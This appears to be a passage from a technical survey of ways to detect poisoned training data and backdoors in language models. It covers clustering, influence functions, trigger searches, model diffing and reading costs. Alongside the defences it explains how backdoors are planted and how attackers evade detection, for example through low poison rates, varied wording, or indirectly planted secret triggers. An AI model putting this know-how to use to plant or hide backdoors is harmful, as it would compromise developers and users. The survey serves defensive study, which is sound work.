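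Answer length may explain part of this result. The gradient is a sum with one term per token, and each term adds at most one direction. A two-token answer can therefore score at most 0.25, while a long answer can score close to 1. Answers in such datasets are often just a name or a date, and the added invitation makes them much longer. If length raises the score, the method would do worse on ordinary chat data, where clean responses are paragraphs long.

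### Clustering the responses

If the attacker wants the same output every time, the defender can search the responses for it without training a model on the data. Chen and colleagues do this in two steps.

One method compares each response in the dataset with a small reference model's answer to the same prompt. For translation, the reference model had 78 million parameters, about a hundredth of the size of the model being protected. The method splits each response into sentences, measures what share of each sentence's word pairs also appears in the reference answer, and keeps the lowest result, because one malicious sentence hardly changes the average of a long response. Examples that score below a threshold are suspicious, either because they contain poison or because the reference model answered badly.

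They then cluster the suspicious responses by their words, using a weighting called TF-IDF. In its basic form, the weight of a word in a response is

number of times it occurs × ln(*N* / *n*),

where *N* is the number of responses and *n* is the number that contain the word. A word that appears in every response has a weight of zero, and one that appears in 2% of them has a weight of ln 50, or about 3.9, for each occurrence. If the attacker adds the same unusual sentence to 2% of the responses, they all share several heavily weighted words and end up close together. K-means groups the responses, and the method treats the loosest group as clean and all the others as poisoned.

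In the main experiments, on two translation datasets and one question-answering dataset, the method caught 95.9% to 99.8% of the poisoned examples with no false positives. The triggers were rare words, combinations of interjections, and a type of sentence structure. Filtering reduced the attack success rate from about 80–99% to zero. The kind of trigger made little difference because the method does not rely on detecting the trigger.

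Both steps are necessary. Comparison with the reference model alone flagged between 11% and 15% of clean examples. When 1% of a 10,000-example set was poisoned, clustering alone flagged between 23% and 44% of clean examples, because the poisoned examples were too few to form a distinct group. Removing most of the clean data first raises the share of poison in what remains. Still, in one test at that poisoning rate, the combined method caught only 65.4% of the examples with rare-word triggers, which would leave about 35 of the 100 poisoned examples in the data.

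The method also discarded 0.04%, 4.7% and 9.4% of the examples in datasets without poison, because its last step accepts only one group as clean. Chen and colleagues concede that their comparison with a reference model is harder to apply to open-ended tasks. Two good translations of a sentence have many words in common, but two good answers to a request for a story may have almost none.

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, show that poisoned examples are hard to detect when they have no fixed output. In their attack, a contributor to a crowdsourced set of mathematics problems adds examples that make the model more likely to reveal other people's contributions. The poisoned responses are ordinary mathematics questions, all different. The researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones and ran three general-purpose detectors of unusual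 text on the prompts, the responses, and both together. Five of these nine combinations found none of the poisoned examples. The best combination, which used only the responses, found 39% of them, and 37% of the examples it flagged were poisoned.

The responses probably gave the best result because a question is unusual where a solution should be. The low recall suggests that the detectors mostly picked up other differences, such as subject and vocabulary. A rule written for this dataset, such as requiring every response to contain an answer, might do better, but the defender would have to think of it first.

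### Which objectives leave a cluster

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) makes a good argument that poisoned examples must have something in common, because a small number of them can change a model only if they push it in the same direction. Its filter for datasets of images paired with text combines several rankings based on repeated phrases and on mismatches between images and text. Across 19 attack configurations, the filter removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data, although some attacks designed to evade it succeeded. A detector that looks for what the poisoned examples share may still fail, because clean examples may share it too.

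A backdoor that always produces the same command, link or slogan leaves the clearest cluster, and TF-IDF clustering suits it well because every poisoned response contains the same words. If the backdoor produces random gibberish instead, the responses share no words to cluster on. Gibberish is still improbable text, so measuring the perplexity of the response, rather than the prompt, should expose it.

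Poisoned refusals on a chosen topic resemble one another, but they also resemble legitimate refusals. The 10,000-example sets of Al Mamun and colleagues included about 300 safety-training examples, three times the number of poisoned examples in their filtering test. A defender who deleted every cluster of refusals would also delete much of that safety training. Responses that comply with harmful requests have no standard wording because each answers a different question, and any cluster would probably reflect the subjects of the requests.

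Poisoned examples that promote a brand or a false claim share at least a name. They may form a cluster if the attacker repeats the same sentences, but if the wording varies, the most obvious group is everything in the dataset about that company or subject, most of it honest. Wrong labels, such as those on the tweets, don't form a cluster in the responses because many clean examples have the same label. Insecure code did not form a reliable cluster in Improta's tests, where a scanner with rules for known security flaws did better, catching about 60% of the poison. Examples that spread a diffuse sentiment or cause general degradation need not share any wording.

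Even when poisoned examples all share the same output, clustering can find them only if there are enough to form a group. The clustering experiments on text used poison rates of 1% or more, and clustering alone was unreliable at 1%. Souly and colleagues needed no more than 90 poisoned examples to backdoor GPT-3.5, which would be only 0.09% of a 100,000-example set.

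## Tracing bad behaviour back to training examples

Influence methods estimate how much each training example changed the trained model's outputs, whereas outlier tests compare the examples with one another. Influence methods assume that poisoned examples have an unusually large effect on at least one output, which is plausible because an attacker inserts them for their effect. If so, these methods can detect a poisoned example even if it looks ordinary. But the defender must train a model on the suspicious data and then decide which outputs to examine, and most outputs may show no sign of the poisoning.

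### The influence function

The obvious way to measure an example's effect is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the outputs, but a set of 50,000 examples would need 50,000 training runs. An influence function estimates the effect from one trained model. The score of a training example for a chosen test output is

influence = *t* · *H*⁻¹ *g*

- *g*, the training gradient, gives for each parameter how quickly the loss on the training example rises as that parameter increases. Training on the example moves the parameters in the opposite direction.
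- *H*, the Hessian, describes how steeply the average training loss curves as the parameters change. Where it curves steeply, the rest of the data holds the parameters in place and one example can hardly move them. Multiplying by the inverse, *H*⁻¹, shrinks the example's effect in those directions and enlarges it where the loss is flat.
- *t*, the test gradient, is the gradient of the loss on the test output, so it shows which parameter changes would make that output more or less likely.

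If an example gets a little extra weight *ε* in the average loss, the best parameters shift by about −*ε* *H*⁻¹ *g*. The loss on the test output then changes by −*ε* times the influence score. A positive score therefore means training on the example made the test output more likely, and a negative score means it made the output less likely. Removing one of *N* examples corresponds to *ε* = −1/*N*, which raises this loss by the score divided by *N*. Some papers put a minus sign in front of the formula, which can reverse the meaning of the scores.

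A toy model has two parameters. The first affects every answer, and the second affects only answers to prompts that contain the trigger. Most of the training data constrains the first, so the loss has curvature 10 in that direction and 0.5 in the other. The test output is the attacker's response to a triggered prompt, and its gradient is (2, 1). Dividing each component by its curvature gives (0.2, 2). The dot product of this vector with a training example's gradient is that example's influence score.

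| Training example | Training gradient | Score without the Hessian | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no trigger | (3, 0) | 6 | 0.6 |
| Clean, trigger with a normal answer | (0, −1) | −1 | −2 |
| Poisoned | (1, 2) | 4 | 4.2 |

The poisoned example scores 0.2 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 4.2, the highest of the three. Without the Hessian, the ordinary clean example would rank first, because it has a large gradient on a parameter that many other examples also determine. The clean example with the trigger has a negative score because training on it weakens the backdoor.

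In a set of 1,000 examples, removing the poisoned one would raise the loss on the attacker's response by only about 0.0042. Fifty similar examples have a much larger combined effect, but Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, point out that adding up individual scores does not give the effect of a group. Repetition can also hide poison, because once a model has learned the attacker's response well, the loss and gradient on each copy are small. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), which tests attribution on invented facts, reports that redundant documents make it less accurate.

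### Why the Hessian needs approximating

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters. For a model with 7 billion parameters, storing it would take nearly 100 million terabytes, and inverting it would be harder still. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) uses an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). EK-FAC treats each layer of the network separately and describes its curvature with two small matrices, one for the signals entering the layer and one for the gradients at its output. It then corrects the estimated curvature in each direction defined by these matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, EK-FAC needs about 50 million numbers instead of 280 trillion. The researchers also add a small constant to the curvature in every direction, because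 the inverse would otherwise be infinite where the loss is flat.

In tests by Grosse and colleagues, EK-FAC estimated influence functions about as accurately as an older iterative method and much faster. But they measured accuracy against the effect of nudging the finished model towards an example while keeping it close to its current state. They acknowledge that influence functions match the results of retraining poorly in neural networks.

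### Starting from a known bad output

If a defender has seen the model misbehave, they can compute the test gradient from the bad output. *Delta-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2026) tested this on image classifiers, starting from a single misclassified image. It found that EK-FAC and TRAK, an approximation that compresses gradients with random projections, often failed to identify the images responsible. In one test with 500 poisoned images among 50,000, TRAK caught 49.8% of the poison with a precision of 1.0%, about the same as flagging half the dataset at random.

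Delta-Influence computes each training image's influence on a misclassified image, then replaces that image's label with a random one, blurs, rotates or recolours the picture, and computes the influence again. The influence of poisoned images should fall sharply, because the altered image no longer shows the association the model learned from them. The influence of clean images changes less consistently. The method repeats the comparison with several alterations and flags the training images whose influence falls sharply in nearly all of them.

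The team tried three attacks on two datasets, removed the flagged images and retrained. They counted an attack as removed if its success rate fell below 5%.

| Method | Recall | Precision | Attacks removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta-Influence | 19–100% | 2.1–37.3% | 6 of 6 |
| EK-FAC alone | 17–100% | 0.4–3.2% | 3 of 6 |
| TRAK alone | 48–100% | 0.2–1.9% | At most 3 of 6 |

Even Delta-Influence flagged mostly clean images. In the worst case, it flagged about 3,700 images to catch 78 of the 125 poisoned ones. Tracing from more misclassified images improves precision, which rose on a third dataset from 49% with one image to 67% with five.

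The 19% recall was measured on Witches' Brew, an attack in which the poisoned images keep their correct labels and carry an imperceptible pattern. Removing the flagged fifth of the poisoned images stopped the attack, while removing the other four fifths instead left it fully effective. The attack therefore depended on the few images with high influence. Another attack, which spreads a pattern across the whole image, stopped only when nearly all the poisoned images were removed.

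Starting from a known poisoned training image was less reliable. This approach found 8% of the Witches' Brew poison on the smaller, ten-class classification task, and the attack still worked every time. Li and colleagues suggest that poisoned images affect one another less than they jointly affect the bad output.

It is unclear how well Delta-Influence would transfer to language models. The method picks a random replacement label from a classifier's fixed list, but there is no such list for chat responses. A defender could pair the triggered prompt with a normal answer instead, though the result might depend heavily on which answer they chose.

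### Searching without a known bad output

A defender who has not seen a bad output can measure the influence of training examples on ordinary inputs. Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, did this for models that summarise documents. Without using triggers, they poisoned fine-tuning sets with summaries that reversed a document's sentiment, added toxic language, changed a fact or skewed the portrayal of a demographic group. After fine-tuning, they averaged each example's influence over 1,000 clean documents and selected the 20% of examples with the largest scores, positive or negative.

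When 10% of the data was poisoned, the top fifth of the influence ranking contained between 71% and 86% of the poison, depending on the model and the objective. In a set of 10,000 examples, this would leave 2,000 candidates, 710 to 860 of them poisoned. The defender then uses separate filters to look for reversed sentiment, toxic language, contradictions with the document and unequal descriptions of groups. The ranking can be computed without knowing the attacker's aim, but each filter is built for a particular aim, so the defender needs a filter for every aim they can think of.

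The paper reports precision of 86% to 96% and recall of 84% to 94% after filtering. This recall is higher than the share of poison in the top fifth, so it must leave out the poison that the ranking had already missed. On that reading, the two steps together catch roughly 60% to 80% of the poison. When the researchers spread the poison evenly across high, medium and low influence, reported recall fell from 90.4% to 73.8%. The calculation is quick at this scale, taking 14 minutes for the smaller models and about three hours for the larger ones.

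Clean documents are a useful test here because the poison changes how the model summarises everything, whereas a backdoor leaves clean inputs almost unaffected. In the two-parameter example, an output without the trigger might have the gradient (2, 0), which would lower the poisoned example's score from 4.2 to 0.2, below the ordinary clean example's 0.6. *Concept Influence* (2026) defines influence only in relation to a chosen behaviour, and the defender doesn't know which behaviour to choose for an undiscovered backdoor, so a better approximation of the Hessian would not help.

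The method in *Detecting Instruction Fine-tuning Attacks using Influence Function* (Li, 2025), revised in January 2026, computes the influence of each training example on a set of test inputs. It then reverses the meaning of those inputs by adding negation and computes the influence again. In sentiment classification, the influence of clean examples should change because the correct label has changed, while the influence of poisoned examples should stay strong because the attacker's keyword is still present. The defender flags examples whose influence is strong and unchanged.

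In a set of 50,000 fine-tuning examples, 1,000 of them poisoned, a single reversal flagged 653, of which 23 were poisoned. Picking 653 at random would have caught about 13. The test inputs were also unusually favourable, because Li chose the 100 with the most poison keywords. A defender who doesn't know the keywords could not do this.

Combining several reversals worked much better, but this result comes from a set of only 1,000 examples. One combination caught 91% of the poison with no false positives, and another caught all of it with 66% precision. Li reports that removing 1% to 3% of the data and fine-tuning again restored nearly clean performance. On a set of mathematics problems, removing the 100 highest-ranked examples stopped the attack without reducing accuracy, although only 15 of the 100 were poisoned. As with Witches' Brew, a small part of the poison may have caused most of the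 damage.

The combined method needed too much memory on a model with 1.1 billion parameters, so Li tried a simple influence threshold on that model instead. The threshold caught all the poisoned examples with a precision of 5.9%. Flagging every example would have given a precision of 5%, because 5% of the data was poisoned.

To trace a backdoor to its training examples, a defender usually needs a bad output to start from. A user may report one, testers may provoke one, or someone may find one by searching for triggers. False claims and brand preferences are easier to notice because they need no trigger, while a backdoor with a secret trigger may produce no bad output until the attacker uses that trigger.

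### Attribution over a pretraining corpus

Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to models with up to 52 billion parameters. This made the Hessian manageable, but they still had to compute a gradient for every training sequence they wanted to score. Scoring the whole corpus would have taken as much compute as pretraining, and they would have had to repeat it for every test output. They used two methods to reduce the compute: scoring only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the test output, and compressing the test gradients so that hundreds fit in memory and could be used in a single pass through the training data.

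The second approach involved scanning at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens, which is about 5 billion tokens, or 0.09% of the Olmo 3 pretraining mix. If the mix contained 250 poisoned documents, a random sample of that size would include fewer than one on average.

Newer methods store the training gradients instead, so the developer computes them once and reuses them for any later output. Uncompressed gradients are too large to store easily, at 62.4 gigabytes per example for a model with 32 billion parameters. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) compresses each one to about 116 kilobytes. Computing and storing each compressed gradient takes a quarter of a second on one Nvidia B200 processor.

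At that rate, the 2.27 million examples in the Olmo 3 reasoning set would take six and a half days on one processor and fill about 260 gigabytes. The 3.87 billion documents in the pretraining mix would take about 30 years on one processor, or 11 days on 1,024, and fill about 450 terabytes. These estimates are rough because the time depends on document length. The expense would be large, but a company able to pretrain such a model could afford it.

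The scores' accuracy at that scale is less certain. Heo and colleagues used fine-tuning data and checked the compressed scores for their larger models against EK-FAC, not against retraining. Tests on pretraining data have been much smaller. *STRIDE* (2026) reports results for models with up to 1.38 billion parameters, trained on up to 18.2 billion tokens. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) used an 8-billion-parameter model but covered only 99,642 sequences, about 51 million tokens.

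Ranking whole documents may also fail when many of them contribute to a behaviour. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues ranked pretraining documents by their influence on toxic outputs. Dropping the top 10% reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. Some documents had scored highly only because they shared common function words with the toxic outputs. Penalising particular tokens during training reduced toxicity far more, by a factor of four to ten. A sentiment planted across many documents could be just as hard to remove by deleting documents.

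Attribution is a poor way to screen a pretraining corpus, even for a developer who can pay for it. It requires a trained model, so it comes too late to keep poison out of that model. For a backdoor, it also requires an example of the bad output. Its precision would probably be very low. Most of the images Delta-Influence flagged were clean when one in a few hundred was poisoned, and in a web corpus the poisoned share could be one in a million.

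Attribution is more promising after an incident. Suppose a company learns that a certain phrase makes its agent run a malicious command. Investigators can first check whether the model did this before post-training. If it did, the pretraining corpus is the likely source. They can then search the corpus for the phrase and the command, and compute influence scores for the documents they find. Scoring 10,000 candidates at the speed Heo and colleagues report would take about 40 minutes on one processor.

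A text search should work best for a backdoor with a distinctive trigger, because few clean documents contain it. It is less suited to a brand preference, because it would return many clean documents about the company. It can also miss the poison. In the largest model that Grosse and colleagues studied, the most influential sequences often shared a theme with the test output but few of its words. In such cases, investigators would need the full set of stored gradients.

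High scores identify only possible causes, so investigators should train a smaller model with and without the high-scoring documents to see whether removing them eliminates the behaviour. If it does, they know which sources to exclude from the next corpus, although the existing model still contains the backdoor.

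## Searching for triggers in the data and in the trained model

A defender usually needs a bad output to trace a backdoor with influence scores, and usually needs the trigger to produce that output. The defender can instead search for the trigger directly, assuming that the backdoor has one, that it takes a form the search can recognise, such as a word or short phrase, and that it has left a mark. In the training data, the mark is a word that nearly always appears with one kind of response. In a trained model, it is an input that abruptly changes the outputs. Once the defender has found the trigger, they can delete the fine-tuning examples that contain it.

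### Counting words in a fine-tuning set

To find a trigger in the data, a defender can group the responses by type and count how often each word in the prompts appears with each type. In text classification, the labels already provide the groups. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, point out that such filters are limited to classification because they need labels, which chat responses don't have. A defender can partly make up for this with rough categories such as refusals, answers in the wrong language, answers containing a link, and gibberish, but these cover only the attack objectives that somebody has thought of.

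Suppose a set of 10,000 examples contains 400 refusals, so the overall refusal rate *p*₀ is 4%. A word appears in *n* prompts, and *k* of them receive a refusal. If the word has nothing to do with refusals, about 4% of those prompts should receive one. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the counts are under the word's own refusal rate, *p* = *k* / *n*, with how probable they are under the overall rate. Its natural logarithm is

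*k* ln(*p* / *p*₀) + (*n* − *k*) ln((1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*₀)),

where the second term is zero if every prompt with the word receives a refusal.

| Word in the prompt | Prompts containing it | Refusals among them | Log-likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nonsense string (the trigger) | 50 | 50 | 161 |
| "explosives" | 80 | 60 | 149 |
| A misspelt word | 3 | 3 | 9.7 |
| "recipe" | 200 | 8 | 0 |

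The trigger ranks first, but "explosives" is close behind because the developers want the model to refuse most requests about explosives. Someone therefore has to check whether each link at the top of the list has a good explanation. The misspelt word is on the list by chance. Three prompts would all receive refusals by chance about once in 16,000 times, so among 20,000 words and phrases that each appear in three prompts, about one would show this pattern. A trigger that appears in only three or four examples is hard to distinguish from these coincidences.

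Counting might work well against the refusal attack of Al Mamun and colleagues, which loss-based filtering missed. There is no good reason to refuse most questions about lawyers, so the word "lawyer" should look odd near the top of the list.

Triggers that combine several ordinary words are harder to find, because each word may also appear in many normal examples. The defender can count pairs instead, but 5,000 distinct words make about 12.5 million pairs, and many more of them will score highly by chance.

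A grammatical pattern or writing style may have no telltale words, which is why deleting improbable words with ONION did not stop the biblical-style trigger. Kim and Lee found that ONION also did little against a sentence-structure trigger, cutting the attack success rate only from 96% to 87% in one test on a Llama 2 model. Word counts would probably miss the sentence structure too, though a defender could count grammatical patterns instead.

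### Extracting a trigger from the model

The other approach is to train a model on the suspicious data and look for inputs that set off abnormal behaviour. Trying every input is impossible, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² triggers of five tokens. Older methods use optimisation to find an input that produces a particular output, so the defender has to know or guess which output the attacker wants.

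Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, narrow the search by getting the model to reveal its own training data. Language models memorise some of what they are trained on, and the team, which works at Microsoft, found that backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets the model write the rest. It does this 510 times with different sampling settings.
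2. It clusters the outputs by the character sequences they share. From the largest cluster, it keeps the strings that appear in at least a third of the outputs.
3. It cuts these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and gives it a score.
4. It tests whether any of the ten best candidates substantially changes the model's answers.

The score in the third step is a weighted sum of three quantities, averaged over the prompts, and a low score is suspicious. The first is the attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate, which tends to be low for a trigger because the model processes it almost separately from the rest. The second is the entropy of the output, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token, which falls sharply if the candidate makes the model always write the same thing. The third is the log-probability,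 with the candidate present, of the answer that the model gives without it. This falls when the candidate makes a different answer more likely.

The team tested the scanner on 41 models, from 270 million to 14 billion parameters, with a backdoor that makes them repeat a fixed hostile sentence. It detected 36 of them. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. In three of the five misses, the scoring step ranked fragments of the hostile sentence above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the strings left after clustering.

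Six more models had a backdoor that made them write insecure code, and the scanner detected five. In one of these it found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Strings other than the exact trigger often activate a backdoor. In the smallest model with the hostile-sentence backdoor, a single token from the five-token trigger worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise reports that words other than the planted trigger can produce harmful answers. A search can therefore expose a backdoor without recovering the exact trigger, but the defender may then not know which string to look for in the data.

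The scanner needs some knowledge of the attacker's aim, although Bullwinkel and colleagues describe it as needing none, because its last step uses a different test for each aim. For the fixed sentence, it checks whether answers to 24 unrelated questions become alike, and for insecure code it runs a program that looks for security flaws. Both tests might miss a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests.

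A bigger limitation is that half of the fine-tuning examples in these experiments were poisoned. The trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the outputs from models with the hostile-sentence backdoor, depending on the model family. If 1% of the examples were poisoned and the model reproduced its data in proportion, about five of the 510 outputs would contain the trigger, which is probably too few to form the largest cluster. Models seem to memorise poison more strongly than this assumption implies, but the experiments don't show how far the poisoning rate can fall before the method fails.

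The scanner also works only if the trigger is a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the sampling step on a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about a book title that would not have activated it. The forum post *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes a different method, which uses the model's internal representations to reconstruct triggers defined by meaning. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

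Defenders may be able to detect a backdoor without finding its trigger. *BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a backdoored model learns a second backdoor more easily than a clean model does. The test compares the two models' loss on examples with a new, artificial trigger, so it requires a comparable model known to be clean. A positive result does not identify which examples to delete.

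### Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning

A developer who fine-tunes a model has a copy from before the fine-tuning. Model diffing compares the two versions to find out what changed. The trigger doesn't have to be a string, or even appear in any test input, but the method works only if the backdoor is a visible part of the change.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared three kinds of diffing on models with 4 billion parameters. Their backdoors produced a fixed reply, worked a topic into otherwise normal answers, complied with harmful requests or took a negative view of one person. The triggers ranged from a rare string to the topic of the prompt. Each method produces ranked lists of tokens that should describe the change:

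- Output diffing runs both models on ordinary text and lists the tokens whose scores the fine-tuning raised most often.
- Activation diffing averages the difference between the two models' internal representations on ordinary text and translates that average into tokens.
- Weight diffing subtracts the old parameters from the new ones, takes the strongest directions in the difference (its top singular vectors) and translates those into tokens.

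How a direction is translated into tokens matters because a direction in the middle of the network passes through many more layers before it affects the output, and a simple translation ignores those layers. The best method in the study was weight diffing with a matrix that approximates the average effect of those layers. Its first ten tokens included a word naming the backdoor in 11 of 12 settings.

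That success rate overstates what an auditor could do. The researchers knew which word to look for, but an auditor would have a handful of lists for every layer and wouldn't know which entries mattered. A list headed by "whale" would look strange after fine-tuning on customer service chats, but refusal words or a politician's name might not. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe their score as a way to compare methods, not as a detector.

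They also trained a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One variant of weight diffing, designed to find the trigger, ranked it first or second when the hidden behaviour did not dominate the training data. But it ranked the trigger just as high in the control, which had no backdoor. Diffing had found a string the model had learned to recognise, so a defender would still have to test whether the string changed the model's behaviour.

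Attackers can evade each kind of diffing. Output and activation diffing mostly failed when the training also penalised the model for departing from its old behaviour on clean inputs. Weight diffing still worked in that case, but failed when the attacker rearranged the model's internal units or trained only certain layers. These evasions require control over the training process, so they are a concern for someone who downloads a finished model, but an attacker who can only add examples to somebody else's fine-tuning set can't use them.

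### Poison with no trigger to find

Like false claims and brand preferences, task-level poisoning needs no trigger. The model inserts the attacker's content whenever it performs one kind of task. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models (2 to 32 billion parameters) on 1,000 clean examples from 20 tasks plus 10 poisoned examples of another task. The poisoned responses mentioned a chosen year, animal, place or person, or any member of a category, such as Central American countries.

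When the task was to write a poem from a title, the planted content appeared in 38.8% of the models' outputs on average. This rate varied widely with the design of the poison. In its most vulnerable configuration, each of 11 models produced the content more than 70% of the time, and the highest rate was 91.5%. Mentioning the content five times in each poisoned response instead of once roughly doubled the rate. The rate fell from 34% for 100-word outputs to 12% for 1,000-word outputs.

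Routine checks did not reveal the attack. The content appeared in fewer than 0.5% of outputs on other tasks, and scores on three standard benchmarks changed by about one percentage point on average. Developers often compute the loss only on the response, but computing it on the prompt as well substantially reduced the attack's success rate.

*PoisonForge* calls the poisoned examples indistinguishable from clean ones, which seems too strong. Each may look natural alone, but they are the only ten examples of their task, and in the simplest version all ten mention the same name. If that name appears in 0.1% of the other responses, the log-likelihood ratio for the task and the name is 10 × ln 1,000, or about 69. A defender who groups the data by task should be able to find this pattern. It would be harder to find if the set also contained many clean examples of the task, or if the responses named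 different members of a category.

*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) looks for task-level poisoning in the trained model, starting from a list of 141 candidate tasks. For each task, the model from before fine-tuning (the original model) continues a set of prompts, and the method measures how much the original and fine-tuned models' next-token probabilities differ along the same text. It keeps the three tasks with the largest differences. Benign fine-tuning also changes these probabilities, so the method then samples 90 responses from each model on each of the three tasks. It reports poisoning if a word or phrase appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses but in none of the original model's.

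The researchers tested the method on 108 poisoned versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, trained with 10, 30 or 50 poisoned examples and 1,000 clean ones. It named the right task for 56 of them. It did better on the 53 attacks that succeeded at least 60% of the time, naming the right task for 45. It flagged one of 30 clean models, because the phrase "make sure" kept recurring in its summaries. The method was worse at recovering exactly what the attacker had planted. Even when given the task, its top candidate matched the complete planted text for only 21 of the 72 models that had a fixed name or sentence to find.

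The method requires the original model, at least the probabilities of the five most likely tokens at each position, and a task list that includes the poisoned task. When the researchers removed that task from the list, the method classified 100 of the 108 models as clean. Testing every task on the list produces too many false positives, flagging 21 of the 30 clean models.

More varied training data made the search harder. With 20 benign training tasks, the method identified the right task for 8 of 12 models, but with 40 or 100 it did so for at most 2. Keeping ten tasks instead of three brought the number back to 8, but generating responses took 3.3 times as much compute.

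The comparison can miss planted content that the original model also produces. It missed two successful attacks that put the word "Birds" into poems, because the original model sometimes wrote about birds too. The same problem would probably arise with a planted preference for a brand, since most models already mention well-known brands. Detecting such a preference would require comparing how often each model recommends the brand, instead of looking for new words.

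### Rare strings in a web corpus

A search for rare strings in trillions of tokens returns mostly harmless ones because the web is full of them. A username, serial number, misspelling, file name or fragment of code can appear in a few hundred documents, just as a trigger might. If a corpus contains 10 million such strings and one is a trigger, a test that wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless strings would return about 10,000 of them. One person working full time would need about five months to check them at five minutes each.

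In practice, the test would probably flag far more. Web documents have no neat response categories, so the defender has to test whether a string predicts the text after it, and many harmless strings do. A licence notice, an error code or a forum signature may be followed by the same text every time. If the test flagged 10% of the harmless strings, checking those would take about 40 years. The test would also miss triggers that are not rare, such as the ordinary file paths used by Hu and colleagues.

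The defender can test the candidates on a trained model by putting each of the 10 million strings in front of three prompts and keeping only the strings that lead to gibberish, harmful compliance or an unexpected command. At about 50 tokens per prompt, this means processing 1.5 billion tokens, or about 0.03% of the Olmo 3 pretraining mix. The test should remove most of the licence notices and forum signatures, but it works only for behaviours the defender thinks to check, and it comes after the most compute-intensive part of training.

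Extracting triggers without a list of candidates takes the same amount of compute however large the corpus is, since it only requires sampling from the model. But Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this only on backdoors planted by fine-tuning. If a model reproduced all its pretraining documents equally often, 250 poisoned documents among the 3.87 billion in the Olmo 3 mix would account for about one output in 15 million. Model diffing is also poorly suited to pretraining, because there is no earlier model to compare with. Comparing the pretrained model with its fine-tuned version doesn't help, since the backdoor may be in both.

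A pretraining corpus can plant a backdoor even if the trigger never appears in it. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) taught models to associate a secret prompt of random tokens with a secret response, though the poisoned texts contained neither and shared no phrases with them. The researchers chose texts that push the model's parameters in nearly the same direction as training on the secret prompt and response would. They wanted to let the owner of a dataset prove that somebody had trained a model on it.

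The researchers pretrained models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters on 5 to 10 billion tokens, of which 0.003% were poisoned. To measure success, they checked whether each of the five tokens in the secret response was among the model's 20 most likely predictions. The rate was 20% for the 135-million-parameter model, 80% for the 360-million and 100% for the 1.4-billion, compared with about 0.04% by chance. Further training on a billion clean tokens made no difference. This measure is more lenient than requiring the model to write the response, so the results don't show that an attacker could reliably produce a chosen output.

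No search of the corpus could find the secret prompt, and getting the model to reproduce memorised data would at best reveal the poisoned texts. Those texts are easier to find than the secret because they are nearly nonsensical. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues report in a 2025 preprint that an open quality classifier rated all of them low quality. They also propose filtering by perplexity, but the poisoned texts' average perplexity of 8.6 under a Llama model is unremarkable for web text, and they give no figure for clean text. They did not try to disguise the texts, relying instead on the size of the corpus to hide them, and they leave to future work whether more natural text could plant the same secret.

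## Reading the examples: human reviewers and language-model judges

The poisoned texts in *Winter Soldier* contained nothing a search could find, but anyone who read them would have noticed that they made little sense. A defender who relies on reading assumes that a careful reader can see what is wrong with a poisoned example, either immediately or after reading a few more like it. The reader can be a person or a language model, and doesn't need to know the trigger or have a trained model to test.

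### How long reading takes

*Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) contains one of the few measurements of how fast people can check examples for poison. Three software engineers each checked sets of 375 code examples. On average they took 44 minutes for the easiest set and 126 for the hardest, or about 7 and 20 seconds per example. The table uses these two speeds and a slower one of a minute per item, and assumes a single reader who works 2,000 hours a year and reads everything once.

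| Items to read | At 7 seconds each | At 20 seconds each | At 1 minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (a sample) | 2 hours | 6 hours | 17 hours |
| 52,000 (a fine-tuning set the size of Alpaca) | 2.5 weeks | 7 weeks | 5 months |
| 260 million (a web corpus) | 250 years | 720 years | 2,200 years |

Even a minute is too short to read most web documents. A 1,000-token document has about 750 words and takes about three minutes to read properly, which would raise the reading time for the web corpus to 6,500 years.

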